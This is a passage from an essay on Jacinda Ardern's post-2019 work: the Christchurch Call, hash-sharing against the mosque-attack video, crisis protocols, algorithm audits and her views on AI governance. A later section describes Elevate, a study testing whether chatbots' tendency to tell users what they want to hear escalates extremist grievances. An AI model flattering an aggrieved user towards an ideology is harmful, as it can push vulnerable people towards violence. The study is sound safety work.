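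A coroner's inquest into how the attacker got his guns is still unfinished. In March 2026, survivors and families asked the Court of Appeal to stop the coroner from calling him as a witness (Hutton, 2026, *Families turn to court in bid to silence mosque shooter*).

### How one video became 1.5 million

The live broadcast had fewer than 200 views, and no viewer reported it at the time. Facebook received the first report 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. The original video had about 4,000 views before Facebook took it down, according to the company's own account, *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019). By then a user of the forum 8chan had posted a link to a copy on another site.

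In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked 1.2 million copies of the video at upload and removed about 300,000 more after they appeared, roughly 17 copies a second in total. YouTube said it received copies at up to one a second, according to Just Security, a US law and policy journal. These numbers cover only the copies the companies caught, and nobody knows how many they missed.

The companies relied mainly on hashes. Software reduces a known video to a string of numbers, its hash, and does the same to every new upload. If the hashes match, the company can block the upload before anyone sees it. Under hash-sharing, companies put their hashes in a common database, so that Twitter, for example, can recognise a file that only Facebook has seen. They do not share the video itself, and it is hard to recreate it from the hash.

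Hash matching can miss altered copies. The simplest kind of hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so companies use hashes that stay similar when two pictures look similar. These can still match a compressed copy. But if someone crops the video, adds a border or films it off a television, the hash may change too much to match, even though any viewer would recognise the footage. A looser match would catch more of these copies, but also more unrelated videos. Someone therefore has to find each new version and hash it separately.

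Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video. Some uploaders edited it to evade Facebook's matching system, many others recorded their screens, and news outlets broadcast parts of it. Facebook began matching the soundtrack as well, which often stays the same when the picture changes. Its AI had not flagged the original stream because it had too few examples of such footage to learn from, and a more sensitive system might have overwhelmed reviewers with clips from shooting games.

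### A law or an agreement

Ardern could have responded with legislation in New Zealand. Within three weeks of the attacks, Australia passed a law that imposed heavy fines on companies that failed to remove footage of such violence quickly. A law binds even unwilling companies, and parliament and the courts decide what is illegal. Evan Henshaw-Plath, a technologist who had moved from the US to Wellington, told RNZ (2022) that regulation was "the only thing that's going to change the behavior of these corporations".

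New Zealand had only about five million people, and the big platforms were based abroad. A company could comply with a New Zealand order by blocking the attacker's video only in New Zealand, but the attacker had wanted a worldwide audience. A voluntary agreement could cover a company's whole service and be ready in weeks. However, the companies had to accept every word of it, and nobody could punish them for breaking it.

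Ardern chose to start with an international agreement, the Christchurch Call, which she and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched in Paris on 15 May 2019. The Call lists regulation among the steps governments might consider, and in 2021 Ardern's government passed a law that let officials order the removal of objectionable material online and made it a crime to livestream it. Starting with an agreement was sensible because a small country had more influence over Facebook while the attack was still in the news.

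The text of the Christchurch Call describes its commitments as "collective, voluntary" and divides them in three.

| Who promised | What they promised |
|---|---|
| Governments | Counter the causes of extremism, for example through education; enforce existing laws; encourage ethical reporting of attacks; consider further action, including regulation |
| Companies | Try to prevent uploads and remove content at once; publish their rules and hear appeals; reduce the risks of livestreaming; report regularly on what they remove; review algorithms that may steer users towards such content |
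| Both together | Develop a rapid joint response to attacks; support research and better detection tools; help smaller platforms; work with civil society; respect human rights |

The companies' promises are more specific than the governments', which is unsurprising because governments convened the meeting. The promise on algorithms is weaker than it looks, because any reporting on the algorithms must not compromise trade secrets.

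### The members and the Americans

Eight companies, 17 governments and the European Commission adopted the Call at its launch, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Eight companies & 17 govts. support Christchurch Call*. Another 31 countries joined that September, and AI companies joined in 2023. By March 2024 the Call described itself as a community of over 130 governments, companies and civil society organisations, as Howell (2024) noted for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. A charity took over the Call's coordination in 2024.

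The United States did not join the Call in 2019, although most of the companies involved were American. The Trump administration endorsed the overall goals but declined to sign, citing constitutional protections for free speech. The Biden administration joined in May 2021, which gave the Call more weight but created no new legal duty for any American company.

### The protocol and the Buffalo shooting

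In 2019 governments and companies had no agreed procedure for an attack like this one. According to New Zealand's foreign ministry (MFAT), they now have three linked crisis response protocols, one each for the Call, the European Union and the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that runs the shared hash database. The ministry also credits the Call with pushing the forum to become an independent organisation with its own staff.

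On 14 May 2022 a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and streamed the attack on Twitch, Amazon's streaming service. Twitch cut the stream within two minutes of the first violence. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) had rehearsed its protocol four days earlier. According to a timeline by ADL, a US anti-hate group, the forum activated the protocol at 4.52 pm, more than two hours after the shooting began at 2.30 pm. Activation alerted every member company and the US government, and let members share hashes of the attacker's footage and manifesto. By the next evening they had shared hashes of about 870 visually distinct items, according to the forum's summary, GIFCT (2022).

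People disagreed about whether this had worked. Paul Ash, the New Zealand official who coordinated the Call, told RNZ (2022) that tools the Call had introduced and supported had kept the video from going "viral". Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in the Counter Extremism Project's *Tech Companies Fail To Stop Buffalo Attack Video From Proliferating Online* that millions of people had already watched and shared it. Farid advised the Project, which campaigns for stricter rules, so both men had a stake in the answer. They may both have been right, because millions of people can seek out and watch a video that stays out of most people's feeds.

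GIFCT's own debrief, *Incident Response* (2022), acknowledged that the 870 items did not show how often people had viewed or shared the footage. It also acknowledged that the database did not yet cover links, so members could not use it to catch a post that linked to a copy on a site outside GIFCT. GIFCT had announced the year before that it would add links. It has since replaced the protocol it used for Buffalo.

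### Looking inside the algorithms

The companies had promised in 2019 to review their recommendation algorithms. InternetNZ's *Realising the potential of the Christchurch Call* reports that several speakers at the Call's summit in New York in September 2022 complained of a lack of progress. Outsiders could not get the data they needed to check the algorithms. Ardern announced the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes at the summit. Its partners were New Zealand, the United States, Twitter, Microsoft and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. Microsoft pledged $500,000.

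The method lets researchers study data without seeing it. In the trial with Dailymotion, a French video platform, the company put its real data on a secure server and gave the researchers made-up data in the same format. The researchers wrote their code using the made-up data and submitted it with an explanation of what they wanted to find out. Dailymotion reviewed the request and let the code run on the real data, and the researchers received only the results. The project also used differential privacy, which adds small random errors to results so that nobody can work out facts about a single user.

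*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the researchers found Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately promote sexually suggestive videos. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that they also found the top 10 per cent of Dailymotion's videos received 75 per cent of its recommendations, while LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly. These results show that the method works, but none of the published analyses OpenMined describes examined extremist content, which was the reason for the project. Beers and Toner also point out that the companies could refuse any question, so the method depends on a company's goodwill even where it has the most to hide.

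### Objections to the Call

The United States objected to the Call in 2019 on free speech grounds, and others shared the concern. Nick Gillespie of the libertarian magazine *Reason* found it worrying that governments and corporations were deciding together what people may say. The Call requires respect for free expression and gives users a right of appeal. But a hash identifies a file and not the reason for posting it, so matching can also remove news reports, as Just Security warned. Facebook banned the Christchurch video even when people shared it to raise awareness or showed only a segment as part of a news report. That seems justified to suppress a murderer's propaganda, though it would be hard to justify for most other content.

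Much depends on what counts as terrorist and violent extremist content, which the Call does not define. Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, praised the promises on transparency but worried about how different governments would use these terms. The signatories include Norway, India and Jordan, which define terrorism differently. Negotiators could hardly have agreed a definition in two months, and nobody needs one to recognise a livestreamed massacre. The lack of a definition is much harder to defend for algorithms, where the hard cases are legal videos that may draw people towards violence.

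The voluntary promises have had mixed results. Companies did build the crisis protocols and reform their forum, but this was also in their own interest, since advertisers don't want to appear beside a murder. They had less to gain from opening their algorithms to outsiders, and they moved slowly on it. A law might have done better on algorithms, but it would have needed the support of a much larger market than New Zealand's.

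The reporting commitments are also weak. Companies promised regular public reports, but without a common format or deadline, and governments promised no reports. At the 2022 summit, Anjum Rahman of the community group Inclusive Aotearoa Collective Tāhono asked governments for reporting that was "consistent and comparable" (Scoop, 2022).

### Is there less of it?

The Call and the industry forum have been active. By June 2022 the forum had started communications about more than 270 attacks in 41 countries. Evidence that people now see less extremist content is much harder to find. Removal counts can't show this on their own, because they rise both when detection improves and when there is more to remove. Comparing Buffalo with Christchurch is more useful, but the available figures for the two attacks measure different things.

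| | Christchurch, 2019 | Buffalo, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Live broadcast | 17 minutes on Facebook | Cut within two minutes of the first violence, on Twitch |
| Copies removed | 1.5 million in 24 hours, by Facebook alone | No comparable figure |
| Distinct versions of the video | Over 800, found by Facebook | About 130, shared by all forum members in 26 hours |
| Total views across the internet | Unknown | "Millions", according to Farid |

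The much shorter broadcast is the clearest improvement, but Twitch decided to end it on its own, before the forum had activated its protocol. The drop from 800 versions to 130 may mean that fewer people were altering the video, or only that companies shared fewer of the versions they found. A better measure would be regular estimates of how many views go to extremist content on each service, based on random samples of what users see, but the Call does not require companies to publish them.

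## Envoy, fellow, AI adviser and author, since 2023

Ardern's first job after leaving office was Special Envoy for the Christchurch Call, which she had worked on as prime minister. Chris Hipkins appointed her in March 2023, two months after replacing her as prime minister, and she started on 17 April.

### An envoy without powers

Hipkins could have handled the Call himself or left it to officials. He chose Ardern because a former head of government could "maintain the Call as a leader-level initiative", according to The Spinoff's *What's going on with Jacinda Ardern and the Christchurch Call?* (2024). Presidents and chief executives were more likely to speak to her than to an official, and Hipkins had an election to fight that year. But her appointment made the Call more dependent on one person, a Labour politician, just when New Zealand might change government.

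The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *The Prime Minister's Special Envoy for the Christchurch Call*, a set of cabinet papers and letters, sets out the terms of the post. Officials classed Ardern as a "Ministerial Advisory Committee of one". She reported directly to the prime minister and could approach governments and companies on his behalf, convene meetings and oversee the Call's work programme, with a particular focus on the algorithms project she had announced in 2022. She could not direct any government agency and had no formal decision-making powers, so Hipkins and Macron still made the decisions.

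Ardern declined to be paid. Cabinet set aside up to $625,000 over two financial years to support her work, including $322,000 for policy and administrative support and $62,000 for travel. Press reports later put the cost at about $500,000 a year and mentioned international travel and security. That figure matches the 2023/24 budget, but only $40,000 of that budget was for travel.

Politicians from the parties now in government had criticised the Call in opposition. David Seymour, the ACT leader, accused Ardern in 2022 of "ineffectually grandstanding", and Simon Bridges, an earlier National leader, described the Call as a "talkfest". Christopher Luxon, who became prime minister in November 2023, was seeking savings across the public sector and could easily have ended her appointment, but he asked her to stay on and told reporters that the Call had done "some good work" on algorithms with technology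 companies. This is modest evidence that the post was useful, since Luxon had little to gain politically from keeping a Labour predecessor in it.

The arrangement lasted until 30 June 2024, when both her term and New Zealand's public funding for the Call ended. A new Wellington-based charity, the Christchurch Call Foundation, took over the next day. Paul Ash, the official who had coordinated the Call, became its chief executive. Ardern became the Call's patron, another unpaid role, in which she promotes the Call and talks to leaders.

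The move protected the Call from New Zealand's budget cuts and elections but made it dependent on donors. *Joint Statement Of Christopher Luxon And Emmanuel Macron* said the Foundation had attracted pledges from philanthropists and members of the Call's community, without naming donors or amounts. That community included 19 online companies. The Foundation may need these companies' money and certainly needs their cooperation, so it has reasons to be lenient with them.

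### Harvard

Ardern combined the envoy post with three fellowships at Harvard from autumn 2023. Two were at the Kennedy School, the university's school of government, where she was an Angelopoulos Global Public Leaders Fellow and a Hauser Leader. The third was at the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. She was its first Knight Tech Governance Leadership Fellow and planned to work on extremist content, platform accountability and AI governance.

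Fellowships like these mostly bring people with experience of government together with students and researchers, so they could succeed without producing major publications. Ardern published her main argument about AI governance that June, before the fellowships began.

### The Call as a model for AI

*There's a model for governing AI* (Ardern, 2023) appeared in the Washington Post on 9 June 2023, just over six months after the release of ChatGPT. Ardern wrote that she was "no AI expert" and would not argue over what oversight should include, and she focused on how to develop it.

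Her argument starts from New Zealand's position after the mosque attacks, when it faced a problem that crossed borders and that no existing institution was equipped to deal with. So she and Macron brought governments, companies and civil society groups together, and they agreed to commitments within two months. Leaders then met every year to choose priorities, while officials ran working groups in between. Ardern credited this method with new crisis response protocols and a stronger industry forum.

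She then argued that AI poses a more severe problem of the same kind. In a passage quoted in NZEDGE's *Jacinda Ardern Says There's a Model to Govern AI*, she wrote that the technology was changing too quickly for "any single regulatory fix". She called collaboration "the only option" because solutions had to work across jurisdictions and adapt as problems appeared, and governments could not produce them without the developers.

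Ardern overstated one of her main pieces of evidence. She wrote that the new protocols had enabled companies to stop the livestream of the 2022 Buffalo shooting within two minutes, but Twitch cut the stream on its own, well before the industry forum activated its protocol. The protocol may have helped companies remove copies of the video.

The larger difficulty is that the Call had an unusually easy target. Almost everyone agreed that the Christchurch video should come down, software could recognise many of the copies, and companies had commercial reasons to remove them. AI presents many different problems at once. The political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman make this point in *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) by contrasting AI with climate change, where the single overriding objective is to lower emissions. A rule that reduces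 AI-enabled fraud may do nothing to stop AI from helping people make biological weapons, and people disagree about how likely some of the worst outcomes are.

The consequences of partial success also differ. If nine companies remove a video and a tenth does not, far fewer people will see it. But Bremmer and Suleyman compare dangerous AI to a virus, because a single malign or "breakout" model could cause havoc even if other developers had trained theirs responsibly. A voluntary agreement is weakest against this danger, since the developer most likely to build such a model is also among the least likely to sign. Even a willing company would lose much more money by holding back its best model than by deleting footage of a murder.

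Ardern's model works better for narrower tasks. AI companies could warn one another about a new form of misuse, share testing methods, or agree in advance whom to contact in an emergency. Each would benefit from what the others knew, as with hash-sharing. But these benefits don't make collaboration the only option. The European Union adopted a binding AI law in 2024. The speed of the technology is a reason to update such laws often rather than do without them, and a yearly meeting of leaders is not especially fast either.

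### Paris, November 2023

Two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, joined the Call at its Paris summit on 10 November 2023, along with the chat service Discord and the video site Vimeo. The participants declared it "inevitable" that terrorists would weaponize advanced AI unless there were safeguards, according to Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content* (2023).

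One worry was that AI would undermine hash-sharing, because an image generator can produce any number of new versions that match no known file. Tech Against Terrorism, which helps platforms deal with terrorist content, estimated that people were creating about 5,000 AI-generated pieces of it a week. Human reviewers could in principle still handle that many, but making more cost almost nothing.

Ardern, who described herself as a "techno-pragmatist", also expected AI to help. She told Axios that it would often find extremist content faster and more reliably than human moderators, and would spare them from watching so much of it. This is plausible for content similar to what a system has seen before, but she was right to say "often", because Facebook failed to detect the Christchurch stream.

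Her main proposal was to "crowd-source the red-teaming" of AI models. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model do something harmful, so that its developer can fix the weakness before others exploit it. Ardern argued that AI start-ups were concentrating on survival and social media companies were cutting their safety teams, so neither could be relied on to do enough alone. Outside specialists also know things that a developer's staff may not, such as the coded language used in far-right movements. The risk is that a wider group of testers learns how to get dangerous answers, so a company would have to vet them or restrict what they could try. Her proposal left open who would pay the testers and whether a developer would have to act on what they found.

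Ardern thought the AI companies were being more open than social media companies had been, and contrasted this with the old pattern of "harm first, retrofit solutions later". She perhaps overstated the difference. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in a statement at the time that his company's most important safety strategy was to "iteratively deploy" its technology as it improved. A company that learns from each release can correct mistakes while they are small, but it still discovers some of the harm after the public has the product.

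She was tougher on the existing members. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, much terrorist footage spread online, and Ardern told Axios that the crisis response protocols had often not been "deployed appropriately". She said some firms were moderating less than before and blamed budget and job cuts. This was a serious admission from the Call's envoy, because the protocols were its best-established achievement. The Call had no penalty for companies that signed it and then cut the staff who carried out its commitments.

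Google and Facebook's owner, Meta, did not attend the summit. Macron said this showed that they "don't want to play anymore", The Spinoff reported. AI companies were joining the Call, but the platforms that Ardern and Macron had designed it for were losing interest.

The following April, Ardern said the crisis response system had been used more than 300 times, according to Tufts Now's *Jacinda Ardern Recalls Facing 'No Easy Decisions'* (2024). She was probably counting every attack that led members to contact one another, because the industry forum had already counted more than 270 such attacks by June 2022. The number is weak evidence of how well companies responded.

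### Testing chatbots

By 2025 Ardern was talking less about AI-generated propaganda and more about what AI might do to the people who use it. At that year's Paris Peace Forum she said AI could provide "interventions and disruption" or "increase radicalization", GZERO Media (2025) reported. She wanted smaller companies to have the tools to respond. The Foundation had already partnered with Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), a non-profit founded by Google, OpenAI, Discord and the games company Roblox. ROOST was developing free software to detect child sexual abuse material, and the Christchurch Call wanted to develop similar tools for terrorist and violent extremist content.

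The Foundation's most substantial work on AI is Elevate, a test of whether chatbots make users' extremist views worse. Mackenzie Rice, an adviser at the Foundation, explained it to the disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz (2026) in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* Safety tests on terrorism had focused on practical help, such as planning an attack or making a weapon. Rice's team wanted to test an earlier stage, when a person has a grievance and may be developing a motive. They suspected that chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear could be dangerous at that point.

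The team tested 11 chatbots in two kinds of conversation. In one, a user looks for information about extremist ideas, and the chatbot has to recognise when to refuse or give only a partial answer. In the other, a user expresses a grievance, and the chatbot has to respond without escalating it into an ideology. Human judges read the conversations and decided by majority whether a chatbot had failed each scenario.

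The judges often disagreed, which is not surprising. Someone who rages at a chatbot about immigrants or women may be moving toward violence, but is far more likely to be venting. A chatbot that treated every angry user as a potential terrorist would be insulting and useless. Rice accepted that people differ over where to draw the line and said the first version was imperfect. Majority voting is a reasonable way to get a result, but the result then depends on who the judges are. The Call has had a similar problem since 2019, because its members never defined terrorist and violent extremist content.

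Elevate nonetheless has one advantage over much of the Call's earlier work, which is that it does not need companies' permission. Researchers needed Dailymotion's consent to study its recommendations, but anybody can put questions to a public chatbot, so the Foundation can compare companies on the same test. This testing cannot show how often real conversations go wrong, or whether a bad answer makes anyone more violent. For that, researchers would need records of actual use, which only the companies have.

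In November 2026 the Foundation and VOX-Pol's institute, which studies online extremism, also published a joint report calling for AI safety tests designed around specific threats, according to VOX-Pol's *Upcoming Webinar* (2026). Ardern has promoted the Foundation's projects, but most of the credit belongs to its staff and partners, who do the research.

### LawZero and the questions she has left open

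On 5 March 2026 Ardern took an unpaid seat on the Global Advisory Council of LawZero, a non-profit in Montréal that is trying to build highly capable AI that is safe by design. Its scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and one of the best-known people warning about its dangers. The only other council member at the time was Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden. LawZero's *Rt. Hon. Dame Jacinda Ardern, Former Prime Minister of New Zealand, joins* (2026) lists fundraising, access to computing power and a larger global presence among the priorities for the council and the board. A former head of government can help with all of these without technical expertise in AI.

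This took her beyond extremist content to the safety of AI in general. In her statement she rejected the "false debate" that society must choose between technological advancement and safety. She is right that the two often go together, since few people want to rely on a system that misbehaves, but sometimes society does have to choose. The hard question in AI governance is who should be able to insist on delaying a model for safety. A company that spends three more months testing a model gives up three months of whatever good it would have done, and may lose customers to a rival that did not wait.

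Ardern does not answer it in the statements described here. She does not say whether governments should license the most powerful models or ever halt development, or what should happen to a company that breaks its promises. She also does not discuss the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI, which is central to Bengio's work. She had a good excuse in 2023, because she had said she was writing only about process, but that excuse is weaker three years later, when she is an adviser to an AI safety organisation.

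Ardern was also reassuring about jobs. At a 2025 conference held by the software company Zendesk, she argued that AI would redefine jobs rather than wipe them out, and that workers' fears came partly from earlier changes that had failed them, according to TechRadar's *Former New Zealand Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern says we should reframe how...* She said governments could help with income insurance and lifelong learning, and cited New Zealand's efforts. Her government had only proposed the income insurance, though, and Hipkins shelved it within weeks of succeeding her, so it never took effect. TechRadar also based its optimism on AI agents needing plenty of human input, but they need much less now.

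She came closer to describing a general approach in 2026, at a Sydney event held by Harvey, a company that sells AI to lawyers. Asked how leaders should act on problems nobody has faced before, she talked about COVID-19 and *Mycoplasma bovis*, a cattle disease that her government had tried to eradicate although no country had done so before. Doraisamy (2026), in *Jacinda Ardern's leadership lessons for lawyers*, reports that she recommended the "path of least regret", trying hard things from the outset and admitting what one does not know.

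Applied to AI, that reasoning would seem to favour strict rules early, because a government can relax them later but may find it very hard to introduce them once a dangerous system is in wide use. New Zealand's elimination strategy followed the same logic. It fits awkwardly with her preference for voluntary agreements, which let companies decide how much to accept. The comparison is also limited, because New Zealand could close its own border and no single country can do the equivalent for AI.

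### *A Different Kind of Power*

Ardern published her memoir, *A Different Kind of Power*, in June 2025. It argues that people who are sensitive or doubt themselves should not conclude they are unfit to lead. She had thought of these traits as weaknesses in herself but came to believe they had helped her govern.

At the Zendesk conference, she gave a short version of the argument about doubt. People who doubt themselves, she said, "will prepare, they will read everything, they will reach out to the experts". They don't assume they already know the answer, so they are more likely to find it. Empathy also helps, because a leader who understands what people are afraid of can explain a difficult decision in terms that make sense to them, making them more likely to go along with it.

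Her record in the first year of the pandemic supports both claims. She listened to scientists, changed course quickly and persuaded most of the country to stay at home. Her later record supports them less. Ministers failed to use the quiet months before Delta to prepare for the end of elimination, so doubt did not reliably lead to preparation. The quarantine lottery took too little account of individual hardship, even under a prime minister known for empathy. An empathetic leader can still run a system that treats people badly, particularly when those people are overseas and voters at home want the border kept tight.

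It is also hard to generalise from one career. Readers learn how a self-doubting person became prime minister, but not how many equally self-doubting people froze when they had to make a decision. The memoir is more convincing as encouragement to people who would otherwise never stand for office than as a theory of who governs well.

Reviewers praised the memoir's candour, especially about her doubts and the strain of the job, but critics complained that it avoids much of her policy record. The omission matters more than it would in most memoirs because the book makes a claim about how to use power. If she had explained more fully why she ruled out a capital gains tax, or why the KiwiBuild housing programme failed, readers could have tested that claim against decisions where kindness to one group meant harm to another.

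### Teaching leadership and giving money away

Ardern had begun promoting the same ideas about leadership before the memoir came out. In June 2024 she announced the Field Fellowship, a 12-month programme for politicians who lead with "kindness and empathy", run with the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party. In *Former New Zealand PM Jacinda Ardern joins pro-war US think tank*, Tom Peters (2024) of the World Socialist Web Site attacked her for the association. His objection to the think tank's politics does not address whether the training works.

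In October 2026 she became a Professor of Practice in the University of Sydney's School of Public Health. She will give guest lectures and masterclasses and mentor students and researchers, focusing on leadership, social cohesion, civic trust and global health, according to Xinhua's *Former New Zealand PM Ardern joins University of Sydney* (2026). It is not a full-time teaching job. Times Higher Education's *Jacinda Ardern to take on professor role at University of Sydney* (2026) describes the role's focus as "empathetic leadership".

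In 2023, Ardern took a role with the Earthshot Prize, Prince William's environmental award. She has also distributed $20 million from the American philanthropist Melinda French Gates through a fund she named the Matariki Fund. Its largest grants went to making childbirth safer in countries in crisis, including Papua New Guinea, and to eliminating cervical cancer in the Pacific, starting with the Cook Islands and Niue, according to The Queenslander's *How Jacinda Ardern spent $20 million on women and girls* (2026). A social media campaign falsely suggested that she had kept the money.

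The Christchurch Call also received a grant, for work on violent misogyny online. Ardern is the Call's unpaid patron, so she earned no salary from it, but she was directing money to a cause she had founded. French Gates's organisation did not require recipients to report how they spent their grants. Judith McCool, who leads the cervical cancer project, valued this flexibility, and small charities can waste a lot of time on paperwork. Still, publishing an account of how the Call spent its grant would have been worth the effort.
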